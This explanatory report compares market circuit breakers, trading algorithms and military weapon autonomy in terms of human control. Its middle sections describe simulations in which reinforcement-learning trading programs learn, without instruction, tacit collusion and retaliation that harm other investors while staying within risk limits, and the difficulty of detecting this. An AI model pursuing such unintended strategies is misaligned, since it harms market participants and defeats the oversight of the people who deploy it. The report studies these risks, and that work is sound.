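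In China, prices had to fall only another 2.1 percent after the first pause to end trading for the day. In the US, they would have to fall another 6.5 percent after the first halt to trigger the second, which would last only 15 minutes. Chinese investors who might need to sell that day therefore had a strong reason to sell immediately.

The prospect of a trading halt can lead investors to sell early and so make the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor with $1 million of shares sees a 30 percent chance that trading will stop until tomorrow, and expects prices to reopen 10 percent lower if it does. Waiting has an expected cost of $30,000. Selling now for 1 percent less than the current price costs $10,000, so the investor sells. The sale pushes the market closer to the limit that triggers the halt, which gives the next investor an even stronger reason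 to sell. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory how trading early in this way can make price swings larger.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors know that they cannot adjust their holdings to news during a halt. They therefore want to hold less before it begins, and the price has to fall far enough to attract someone willing to hold through the halt. As a result, volatility rises faster and faster as the market nears the threshold.

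They then examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the model predicts, when the distance shrank, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading volume grew. But traders are likely to be frightened after a fall of 5 or 6 percent whether or not the market has a breaker, so the pattern alone can't show how much of the fear the breaker caused.

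Brogaard and Roshak's contrary result is for single shares and may not apply to market-wide halts. An investor who cannot sell one share can sell a similar one, or sell an index future as a hedge, but a market-wide halt prevents those trades too. Single-share results from other countries are mixed. In Taiwan, for instance, researchers found that prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit and only weakly towards the lower one.

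Whether a circuit breaker helps depends partly on why people are selling. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a halt can make investors better off if they are mostly speculating irrationally, and worse off if they are trading to share risk. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models runs in which traders sell only because they fear a future shortage of buyers, and finds that a well-set breaker can prevent them.

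Whether a halt helps also depends on what people can learn during it. In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) ran a laboratory market in which participants feared being forced to sell later and received news over time. When the news was unreliable, circuit breakers could make participants trade worse.

Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and looking for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. Exchanges could also make halts less predictable. Guillaumie and colleagues found that only about half of the European venues they examined published their thresholds. Keeping a threshold secret prevents traders from racing to beat it, but also from preparing for it, and the researchers found no clear evidence on which effect matters more.

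### Halts at night

Until recently, US exchanges could design their safeguards for hours when most traders were at work. Regulators have now approved plans by several exchanges to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. The daytime price bands apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm, so the exchanges proposed separate bands for 9 pm to 4 am. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the proposal in August, and the new bands are due to take effect on 6 December 2026.

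For most shares, the overnight band runs from 20 percent below the lower of two prices to 20 percent above the higher. The two prices are the official close and the last ordinary-sized sale by 7:45 pm. If a share closes at $100 and that last sale is at $90 after a poor earnings report, the band runs from $72 to $120. The exchanges chose 20 percent because private trading venues that already operate overnight use that figure.

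Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight bands do not move with the market, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading. If news at midnight made the share worth $60, nobody would want to pay $72 and no venue could accept less, so there would be no trades. The share's main exchange may then halt trading for the rest of the overnight session, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band. The SEC reasons that more buyers and sellers are likely to be present when trading resumes.

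The machine therefore blocks extreme prices, but a person decides whether to stop trading, at an hour when few people are working. Sterling's fall in 2016 came at a similar hour. A halt declared at 11 pm would last at least five hours, while a daytime pause lasts five minutes.

The SEC received no comments on the proposal before approving it, but participants at its September 2026 roundtable on 24-hour trading warned that price bands could leave shares trading at unrealistic values, as Clancy (2026) reported in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*. One way to avoid this is to let the reference price move overnight. The exchange operator MEMX suggested in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), an analysis of a poll of its members, that this might suit a handful of heavily traded shares, with auctions setting the new price after a pause. Most shares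 may have too few traders at night for an auction to produce a reliable price.

The exchanges describe the new bands as interim. They will collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules.

### What a halt needs

A halt needs an authority that can stop all the parties, a trigger that a machine can measure, and a paused state that is safer than continuing.

Even in the US, that authority is divided among several bodies. The futures exchange does not receive the data feed that carries the stock exchanges' halt messages. In March 2020, its staff waited on a conference call for the NYSE to announce each halt, then stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after share trading had stopped. Some 4,400 contracts traded in the gap. The arrangement worked because everyone had agreed beforehand to halt on the same trigger.

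In Europe, trading in a share can pause on its main exchange while smaller venues remain free to trade it. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the smaller venues nearly stopped anyway, because traders waited for the main exchange to set a price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. Nobody has to order the halt, but it depends on traders at all the smaller venues using the same exchange as their reference for prices.

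Crypto exchanges had no shared trading halt when prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025. Many of their customers trade with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $10,000 to hold a $100,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange's software closes the position shortly before that, which is called automatic liquidation. As with stop-loss orders, one forced sale can trigger the next.

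If an exchange can't close a losing position at a price that covers the loss, and its reserve fund can't make up the difference, it may use auto-deleveraging, in which its software closes profitable positions on the other side of the market whether or not their owners agree. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of a coin on one exchange and has bet $1 million against it on another. A fall in price should cost this trader nothing. But if the second exchange closes the winning bet, the trader still holds the falling coin and may have to sell that too. Each exchange protects its own solvency but passes the risk on to others, and no authority could pause them all. Scharre raises the same problem about war, which he says nobody can halt.

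The trigger must also measure what people are worried about. On 24 August 2015, the computer applied the market-wide breaker's rule correctly but to out-of-date prices, so there was no halt even though the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8 percent. SEC staff explained the problem in a research note that Hedge Fund Alpha republished as *Equity Market Volatility*. The official index used prices from each share's main exchange, and for shares that the NYSE had not yet opened, it still used Friday's closing prices. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. At the prices at which the shares were actually trading, the fall was about 8 percent, enough for a halt.

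During a halt, investors still own the same shares and can usually cancel orders, but they remain exposed to news. If price changes are random, their typical size grows with the square root of time, so a 15-minute halt exposes an investor to about a fifth of a normal trading day's movement and a five-hour halt to nearly nine-tenths. Someone who trades with borrowed money may not be able to withstand price moves that large. A crypto exchange that paused alone would face the same problem, because prices elsewhere would keep moving while its customers' losses grew beyond their deposits.

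## Has trading strategy stayed in human hands?

Risk limits and trading halts restrict what a program may do but leave open what it does within those bounds. People used to decide that too, because they wrote the program's rules. Some programs now learn their rules from data or experience, so people may no longer choose the whole strategy.

### Goal, method and limits

A trading firm can keep or give up control of each of three parts of its strategy: the goal, the method and the limits. The goal is the result it wants, such as a profit or a sale at low cost. The method is how it pursues the goal, including the signals it acts on, the size and timing of its trades and its response to rivals. The limits are the most it may trade, hold or lose.

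| System | Goal | Method | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VWAP execution algorithm | A person orders the sale of a million shares | People write the formula and the program applies it | People set them |
| Market-making program with written rules | People decide to earn the gap between buying and selling prices | People write the rules and the program applies them | People set them |
| Program that learns by trial and error | People define a reward, such as profit | The program develops it | People set them |
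| Agent built on a language model | People describe it in words, which the model interprets | The model works it out as it goes | People set them |

When a program learns by trial and error, people no longer choose the method, but they still define the goal exactly, as a number. With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the goal is also less exact. Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade* describes trading by such models as having "no clear rules or objective function".

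### Programs that learned to hold back

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to favour the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which such programs trade against each other.

In each period of their main experiments, two programs receive the true value of an asset that lasts only for that period, and each chooses how much to buy or sell. Some simulated investors trade at random, and others respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' and random traders' orders. Each program's only reward is its own profit, and the programs can't communicate or see each other's orders.

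A simplified example shows what they stand to gain by holding back. Suppose both programs know that an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1:

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
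| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both do better if both hold back, but each could earn still more by buying extra shares while the other holds back. Human traders would normally need an agreement, or at least a shared understanding, to resist that temptation.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

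new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Dou and colleagues set α, the weight on the latest result, at 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profit, at 0.95. The programs choose order sizes almost at random at first, then increasingly choose the size with the highest estimate.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until the programs' choices had stayed the same for a million periods in a row. When there was little random trading and many investors responded only to price, the programs captured about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level.

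### Two ways of reaching the same result

In that quiet market, both programs limited their trading until the price moved too far, then traded aggressively for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues tested for it by forcing one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program made money and the other lost. The larger order triggered aggressive trading by both programs in the next period, and both lost money.

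Early in training, each program estimated that aggressive orders would be the most profitable, because the other was still trading at random. Once both traded aggressively, their profits fell, and so did their estimates for aggressive orders. Eventually the estimates favored smaller orders after a moderate price movement but still favored aggressive ones after a large movement. The programs had learned which order size was most profitable after which price. Together those habits worked like a threat of retaliation, although neither program had calculated that the other might retaliate. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' information, the extra profit disappeared.

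More random trading also made this strategy impossible, because neither program could tell from the price what the other had done. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason.

Suppose a program's estimate is 1,000 for a large order, which is correct, and 980 for a smaller one. If random trades cause a loss of 5,000 on the large order, and the best estimate for the next situation is 1,000, the formula cuts the large order's estimate to 949.5. The program switches to the smaller order and rarely tries the large one again, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. If random trades instead cause a gain of 5,000, the estimate rises to 1,049.5. The program then keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results gradually bring the estimate back down.

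Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on large orders, which are more exposed to random trades. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning because the programs discard aggressive orders too early. Both programs become too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively in this market, the other did not respond.

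In both cases the programs' profits came at other investors' expense, and prices reflected less of what the programs knew. In the simplified example, the asset is worth $12 more, but its price rises by $8 when the programs compete and by only $6 when they hold back. The effect generally weakened as the researchers increased the number of programs from two to nine.

Nobody had instructed the programs to cooperate, and ordinary risk limits would not have stopped them. They traded less and made more money than they would have by competing.

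### Objections to the simulations

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. The objection has some force for over-pruning, which Dou and colleagues accept would not count as collusion under the definition used in an influential earlier study. But the lack of intent makes the result important to the question of who controls strategy, because if two traders had agreed to hold back, a person would at least have chosen the strategy.

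A more practical objection concerns training. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per millisecond, the shortest would take most of a trading day and the longest more than eight years. Yang (2025), in a discussion also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether firms train programs for that long, and whether they have enough data when market conditions keep changing.

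Dou and colleagues answer that firms commonly train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. That solves the problem of time, but their two programs learned together, while rival firms train theirs separately. Programs trained separately might not fall into the same pattern when they trade in the same market.

Researchers also disagree about whether better programs would behave this way. Lillo and Macrì (2024), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, describe earlier work attributing such results to simple programs that explore too few alternatives. But newer methods may not remove the problem. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that Frick (2026) found above-competitive prices after much shorter training with a modern method. Frick studied sellers setting prices for goods,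 so the finding may not hold for securities.

Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. It shows that learning programs can arrive at a joint strategy nobody gave them, but it does not show that any have done so in a real market.

### The same behaviour in an execution task

The programs in those simulations chose what to buy or sell, which is already part of a trading firm's strategy. An execution algorithm has a narrower job, so it should leave less room for a strategy to emerge. Koulouris and Campajola (2026) tested this in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* with a version of the Almgren–Chriss model.

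Two programs each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps at the lowest possible cost. Every sale lowered the price for both. Competing sellers each rush to sell before the other pushes the price down, which raises costs for both. Their combined cost would be lowest if each sold ten units at every step. Each program saw the price and its own past trades, but not the other's.

In all ten pairs the researchers trained, both programs sold more slowly at the start than competing sellers would and had lower costs, though not the lowest possible. The researchers then made one program open with a trade from a schedule they had found to be profitable against an opponent that didn't react. The other program responded by selling faster from the second step to the fifth, which lowered the price while the first still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the first program lost more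 from this response than it had gained.

Retaliating hardly changed the second program's own costs. Some nearby schedules would have cost it less and hurt its rival less, but it had learned the more punishing one.

These results weaken the objection about training time. Each pair trained for 40,000 rounds of ten steps, or 400,000 steps, which is a fiftieth of the shortest run by Dou and colleagues. But the simulated price had almost no random movement, and Dou and colleagues found that retaliation breaks down when random trading hides what the other program has done. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only two sellers and one kind of deviation, and they say future work should add more sellers, more kinds of deviation and noisier prices.

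If the result holds in noisier markets, a firm can't keep strategy in human hands just by restricting a learning program to execution. The person still chooses what to sell and by when, but the program may learn how to treat a rival seller.

### What trading firms used in 2026

Firms seem to have handed over much less than these experiments might suggest. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). She added that this "could change quickly".

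Breeden's source was *AI in Trading*, published in February 2026 by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for trading. FMSB found that AI in trading most often supplies one input to a larger system. For example, a model may forecast the day's volume for a VWAP algorithm that otherwise works as usual. In other cases, AI chooses the venue for an order. FMSB found no fully autonomous AI in wholesale trading and did not believe that firms were using generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly.

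FMSB based its review on discussions with its members, who have an interest in showing that their controls work. But a European survey, ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), had similar results. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Another 19 helped to choose the mix of investments in a portfolio, which is closer to strategy. About 17 percent of all the uses involved agents, mostly for internal work. The survey counted each use equally, whether the program traded billions or summarised documents.

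This also helps explain a seemingly contradictory figure. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used AI agents, but a bank can use an agent to check documents without letting it trade.

There are marginal exceptions to human control of strategy. Lopez Lira reports investment strategies based on language models with tens of millions under management. The models can, for instance, classify a headline as good or bad for a company's shares. No one writes a rule for each kind of headline, so the model's classification becomes part of the strategy.

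FMSB also considers a hypothetical case in which two firms use reinforcement learning to make markets in corporate bonds. Each program adjusts its prices and order sizes with little human input. A program might treat a price movement that it caused as a signal to trade more. It might also learn to spoof because spoofing gets its other orders filled, even though no one intended it to.

FMSB considers the risk of collusion between such programs the same in principle as between two human traders. The simulations by Dou and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their programs colluded without communication or shared intent. They point out that people are widely thought to need communication to keep collusion going, and competition law looks for evidence of communication or shared intent.

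### Many agents reacting alike

Programs can act together without learning from one another. If many funds use the same language model, they may interpret the same news the same way, which economists call herding.

Suppose 20 funds own the same shares, and each can sell up to $50 million of them a day. If the funds judge a piece of news independently and two decide to sell, those two sell up to $100 million in total. If all 20 rely on the same model and it recommends selling, they may sell $1 billion without any fund exceeding its limit.

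Central banks have begun to study how likely this is. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares their choices with those of fixed-rule programs. The researchers want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, particularly under stress. According to the project's poster, they also aim to test ways to influence the agents' behaviour, and they plan to produce a proof-of-concept report.

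The Bank described similar simulations in April, after Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and wrote that finance firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. As one remedy, the Bank may explore building public aims into the agents' goals, for example by reducing an agent's reward if it sells heavily into a falling market.

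This would let regulators set part of the program's goal, though the firm would still choose to pursue profit. Firms would probably resist if the added goal reduced their returns, and regulators would have to define "don't make a crash worse" in terms a program could measure.

In the June speech, Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To stop only the AI models, a regulator would first have to know which orders came from them. European firms must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but a regulator would need that information from every firm within seconds.

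Stopping the models could also remove buyers from a falling market, as firms' automatic pauses did in 2010. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of a related problem in February, at a forum the Bank runs with the FCA. Some members asked whether a kill switch might unintentionally disrupt critical functions. Members also discussed how agents could leave so little time for decisions that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up.

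Approving each action in advance would avoid the need for a fast reaction, but Breeden thinks relying on a person in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. In the same month as the Consortium meeting, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that people in the industry had told the Bank much the same.

### Whether limits are enough

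Firms can reasonably reply that people still make the decisions that matter most. They choose what a model may trade, how much capital it gets and how much it may lose, and they can withdraw it. FMSB stresses that price, size and position limits are kept outside the AI, so a model can't send an order that exceeds them. It also wants each trading agent to have one named person responsible for its code and another for its use. At Tyler Capital, a machine-learning system developed the strategies, but the head of trading could take the firm out of the market.

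Simple limits can also work well without any understanding of the trading method. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did, but only when a budget rule prevented them from trading at a loss. Random programs can't learn to exploit a rule or adapt to each other, so the experiment is weak evidence about programs that can.

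People don't usually understand the methods of everyone they entrust with money. An investor may give a fund manager a mandate, cap the risk and withdraw the money if the results are poor, without knowing why the manager buys any particular share. The investor controls how much money is at risk, but the manager chooses the strategy.

A firm that sets limits on a learning program is in much the same position. It can withdraw the program, but that power is useful only if the firm has a reason to use it. A program that has learned, along with its rivals, to hold back from competing makes good profits and stays within its limits, so the firm has no obvious reason to withdraw it.

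FMSB proposes monitoring the output of models whose methods nobody can explain. This works well for price forecasts, which a firm can later compare with actual prices. Collusion is much harder to detect this way, because the firm would need to know what it would have earned in a competitive market. The researchers knew that figure only because they had built the market themselves.

Koulouris and Campajola's test suggests a better check. Someone can force one program to depart from its usual behaviour and observe how the other responds, without having to explain either program's calculations. A firm can run this test on copies of its own program but not on a rival's, which it can't access. A regulator could in principle require both firms to supply their programs. In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, asks whether supervisors need additional powers for cases where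 interactions between models disrupt a market.

Scharre treats the ability to predict a system's behavior as half of control. By that standard, a firm that sets only the goal and the limits controls its exposure but not its strategy. To control the strategy, its staff must know how the program will respond in the situations that matter and be able to reject that response before it trades, though they don't have to follow every calculation. Similarly, an officer working from an AI-generated target list can cap the number of strikes without knowing why a particular target is on the list.

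## How do armed forces separate engagement from operational command?

A warship's crew may detect a missile less than a minute before it arrives. Navies and armies therefore make much of the decision to fire in advance, as trading firms do with the decision to trade. Officers choose the mission, set the conditions, area and time limits for firing, and keep a way to stop the weapon.

### How the parts match

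The table compares the fund's sale of a million shares with an invented mission, escorting a convoy through a strait:

| In trading | Selling a million shares | In a military force | Escorting a convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sell within five days at low cost | Commander's intent | Get the convoy through by tomorrow evening |
| Parameters | 10 percent of volume, no lower than $48 | Engagement rules loaded into the system | Fire at anything below 100 metres that approaches faster than 250 metres a second and gives no friendly signal |
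| Risk limits | 10,000 shares per order | Bounds on area, time and target type | Missiles only, within 30 km of the ship, until the convoy leaves the strait |
| Kill switch | Cancel open orders and send no more | Hold-fire order | Stop firing at once |

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended end state. Armies write one so that subordinates can depart from the plan when it stops making sense. For example, a platoon ordered to seize a bridge so that supply lorries can cross will look for a ford if it finds the bridge destroyed. In trading, a mandate to sell can be converted into numbers with little loss of meaning, because an execution algorithm can work without the fund's reason for selling. When officers convert their intent into engagement rules, the rules contain the plan but not its purpose, so the machine has no basis for determining when to abandon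 the plan.

A trader's parameters refer to prices and volumes that the exchange reports. The volume count was accurate even in the 2010 flash crash, when it was a poor guide for the seller's algorithm. A radar also measures speed and height fairly directly, but whether an object is hostile has to be inferred. Air defence units had graded rules for handling that uncertainty long before computers applied them. In US doctrine, a crew under "weapons free" may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The commander who picks the rule chooses whether to accept a greater risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft or of letting a hostile one through, much as a trader chooses which risk to accept in setting λ.

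Trading limits and military limits correspond less closely, because a position limit roughly caps how much a firm can lose, while a boundary on a map restricts only the number of chances to make a mistake.

US air defence doctrine distinguishes a cease-fire order, which lets missiles already in flight continue, from a hold-fire order, under which crews must also stop those missiles if they can. In this respect, a hold-fire order can do more than a trading firm's kill switch, which can't recall a completed trade. But a hold-fire order has to reach the weapon, and it can't reach a drone that has flown into jamming. The nearest substitute is an expiry time that the operator sets before launch, like an order to sell that lapses when the market closes.

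### Aegis

The US Navy has used the Aegis combat system, which connects a ship's radars, computers and missiles, since 1983. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how crews prepare it by writing rules called doctrine statements. Each rule covers a kind of object, defined by features such as speed, altitude, course and response to a friend-or-foe signal. Crews also choose how much Aegis does by itself for each kind.

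At the lowest level of automation, the crew directs the engagement. At the middle levels, Aegis does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile launches. At the highest level, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the criteria in the doctrine statement unless someone stops it. A captain can have several statements active at once, so the ship can fire automatically at fast objects skimming the sea while a person decides about everything else. The fire inhibit switch, a physical key, blocks all launches until someone turns it.

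The highest level is useful when a missile leaves the crew little time to respond. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying at 5 metres from a radar 20 metres above the water until the missile is about 28 km away. The missile covers that distance in about 40 seconds at twice the speed of sound, or about a minute and a half at just below the speed of sound. The crew has to detect, identify and hit it within that time, and may want time for a second shot.

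The captain therefore mostly judges the surroundings. In mid-ocean during a war, almost anything that fits the statement for a fast, low missile will be such a missile. Near a busy airport in peacetime, an airliner could fit a looser statement. This is the same kind of decision as authorising a market-making program to trade in one market but not another, and it is valid only while the surroundings stay the same.

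Human approval does not guarantee that an engagement decision is correct. While fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards them.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

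The Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air defence system, can also operate with or without approval for each shot. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, one in each mode. Scharre reconstructs both cases from Army research and a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

In late March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have exposed the error, but it didn't work. The Defense Science Board noted that this system had performed badly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The battery needed a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the launch, which killed the Tornado's crew. An internal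 Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

Three safeguards had failed together, but the operator was barely an independent check. Suppose the computer misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000, the identification signal fails one time in ten, and an operator who checks independently misses one error in ten. If the failures are unrelated, the battery fires at one friendly aircraft in 100,000. If the operator approves whatever the screen shows, it fires at one in 10,000, the same as with no operator. The Citigroup trader in 2022 was in a similar position, confirming an order against a field that a failed data feed had made wrong.

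After the Tornado shootdown, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false track, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars unusually. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare to engage. But the battery was in automatic mode, where "ready" meant that it could fire at any active threat, and it fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it hit the F/A-18, though its seeker may have locked on to the nearby jet.

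The operator either didn't know the battery was in automatic mode or had forgotten. The Army had added standby as a safeguard after the first accident, and the operator removed it by preparing to fire. The errors at Knight and Citigroup also happened because a machine did something a person didn't intend. At Citigroup, other limits then blocked most of the mistaken order, but once the battery was ready, it had no other safeguard to prevent the launch.

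The two aircraft made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, or one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. A trading firm that sends millions of orders has the same problem, though it can afford the financial losses from most of its errors.

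CNAS, the think tank where Scharre worked, later published a report on the Patriot by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system for years. Hawley traces the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the faults and changed how it trains operators.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive keeps a human in the loop, but the directive's policy section doesn't require a person to approve each engagement.

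The directive's closest equivalent to a risk limit is a rule about time and place. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The European trading rule that requires an algorithm to be switched off after a preset number of repetitions works in much the same way.

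The policy section sets no maximum area or time, so the protection depends on what the commander chooses. A simple estimate shows how much that choice matters:

expected mistaken strikes = civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of misidentifying each one

Suppose a drone encounters 0.03 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and misidentifies 2 percent of them. If it operates in a 10 by 10 km box for two hours, it encounters six vehicles and makes 0.12 mistakes on average. In a 20 by 20 km box over eight hours, it encounters 96 and makes nearly two. The larger area and longer duration multiply the expected harm by 16, even though the drone's error rate is the same.

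The estimate treats mistakes as independent, although software tends to repeat them. If one drone mistakes a particular model of delivery van for a rocket launcher, it will probably do so whenever that model passes, and so will every other drone with the same software. Scharre warns of this kind of simultaneous failure across many weapons.

Drones in Ukraine have operated with a limit on area but almost none on target type. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Operators had chosen the area, and AI picked the targets. The drones' maker said of such an area that "we know everything will be dead".

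The opposite arrangement failed in July 2026, when Russian operators programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region. The drone flew without a link to any person, failed to fly over a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Restricting the drone to a narrow type of target did not limit where it would explode if it missed.

Directive 3000.09 also deals with the confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18. It requires controls to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Controls built to that standard would have shown the battery's operator that setting it to "ready" would make it fire.

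Under the directive, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before armed forces use it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. European trading firms must also get approval for material changes to an algorithm. When the directive came out, Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons and that officials could waive most of the review for urgent military needs. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers.

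Some weapons don't need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. Air defence systems like Aegis and the Patriot fit that description. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and controls. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, although Scharre considers a flash war most plausible in cyberspace.

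### Whether the 2023 text still applies

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described reviews under the existing directive as current practice. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement since.

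US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Others wanted clearer terms, and a July article on the law site Just Security complained that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" weapons. The 2003 shootdowns show why the difference matters, because the battery that hit the Tornado waited for approval and the one that hit the F/A-18 did not.

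According to Wood and Hamilton, there is pressure to speed up the reviews because armed forces want to retrain a weapon's software on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Skipping the tests isn't safe, because a small change in the data can alter the software's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. They propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence firms to review a weapon while engineers develop it. Trading firms can test a new algorithm more easily, on past market data and small live orders.

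The Pentagon may also lack the staff to supervise all this. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, as reporting that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

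Trump's memorandum also requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. In US share trading, by contrast, a broker has to be able to block its customers' orders. Before the memorandum, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March.

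### Human command with machine control

Aegis and Patriot automate the defence of a ship or a site. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) proposes extending the division of work between humans and machines to a whole operation, under the heading "Human Command and Machine Control". The study, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, is the fullest design of this kind.

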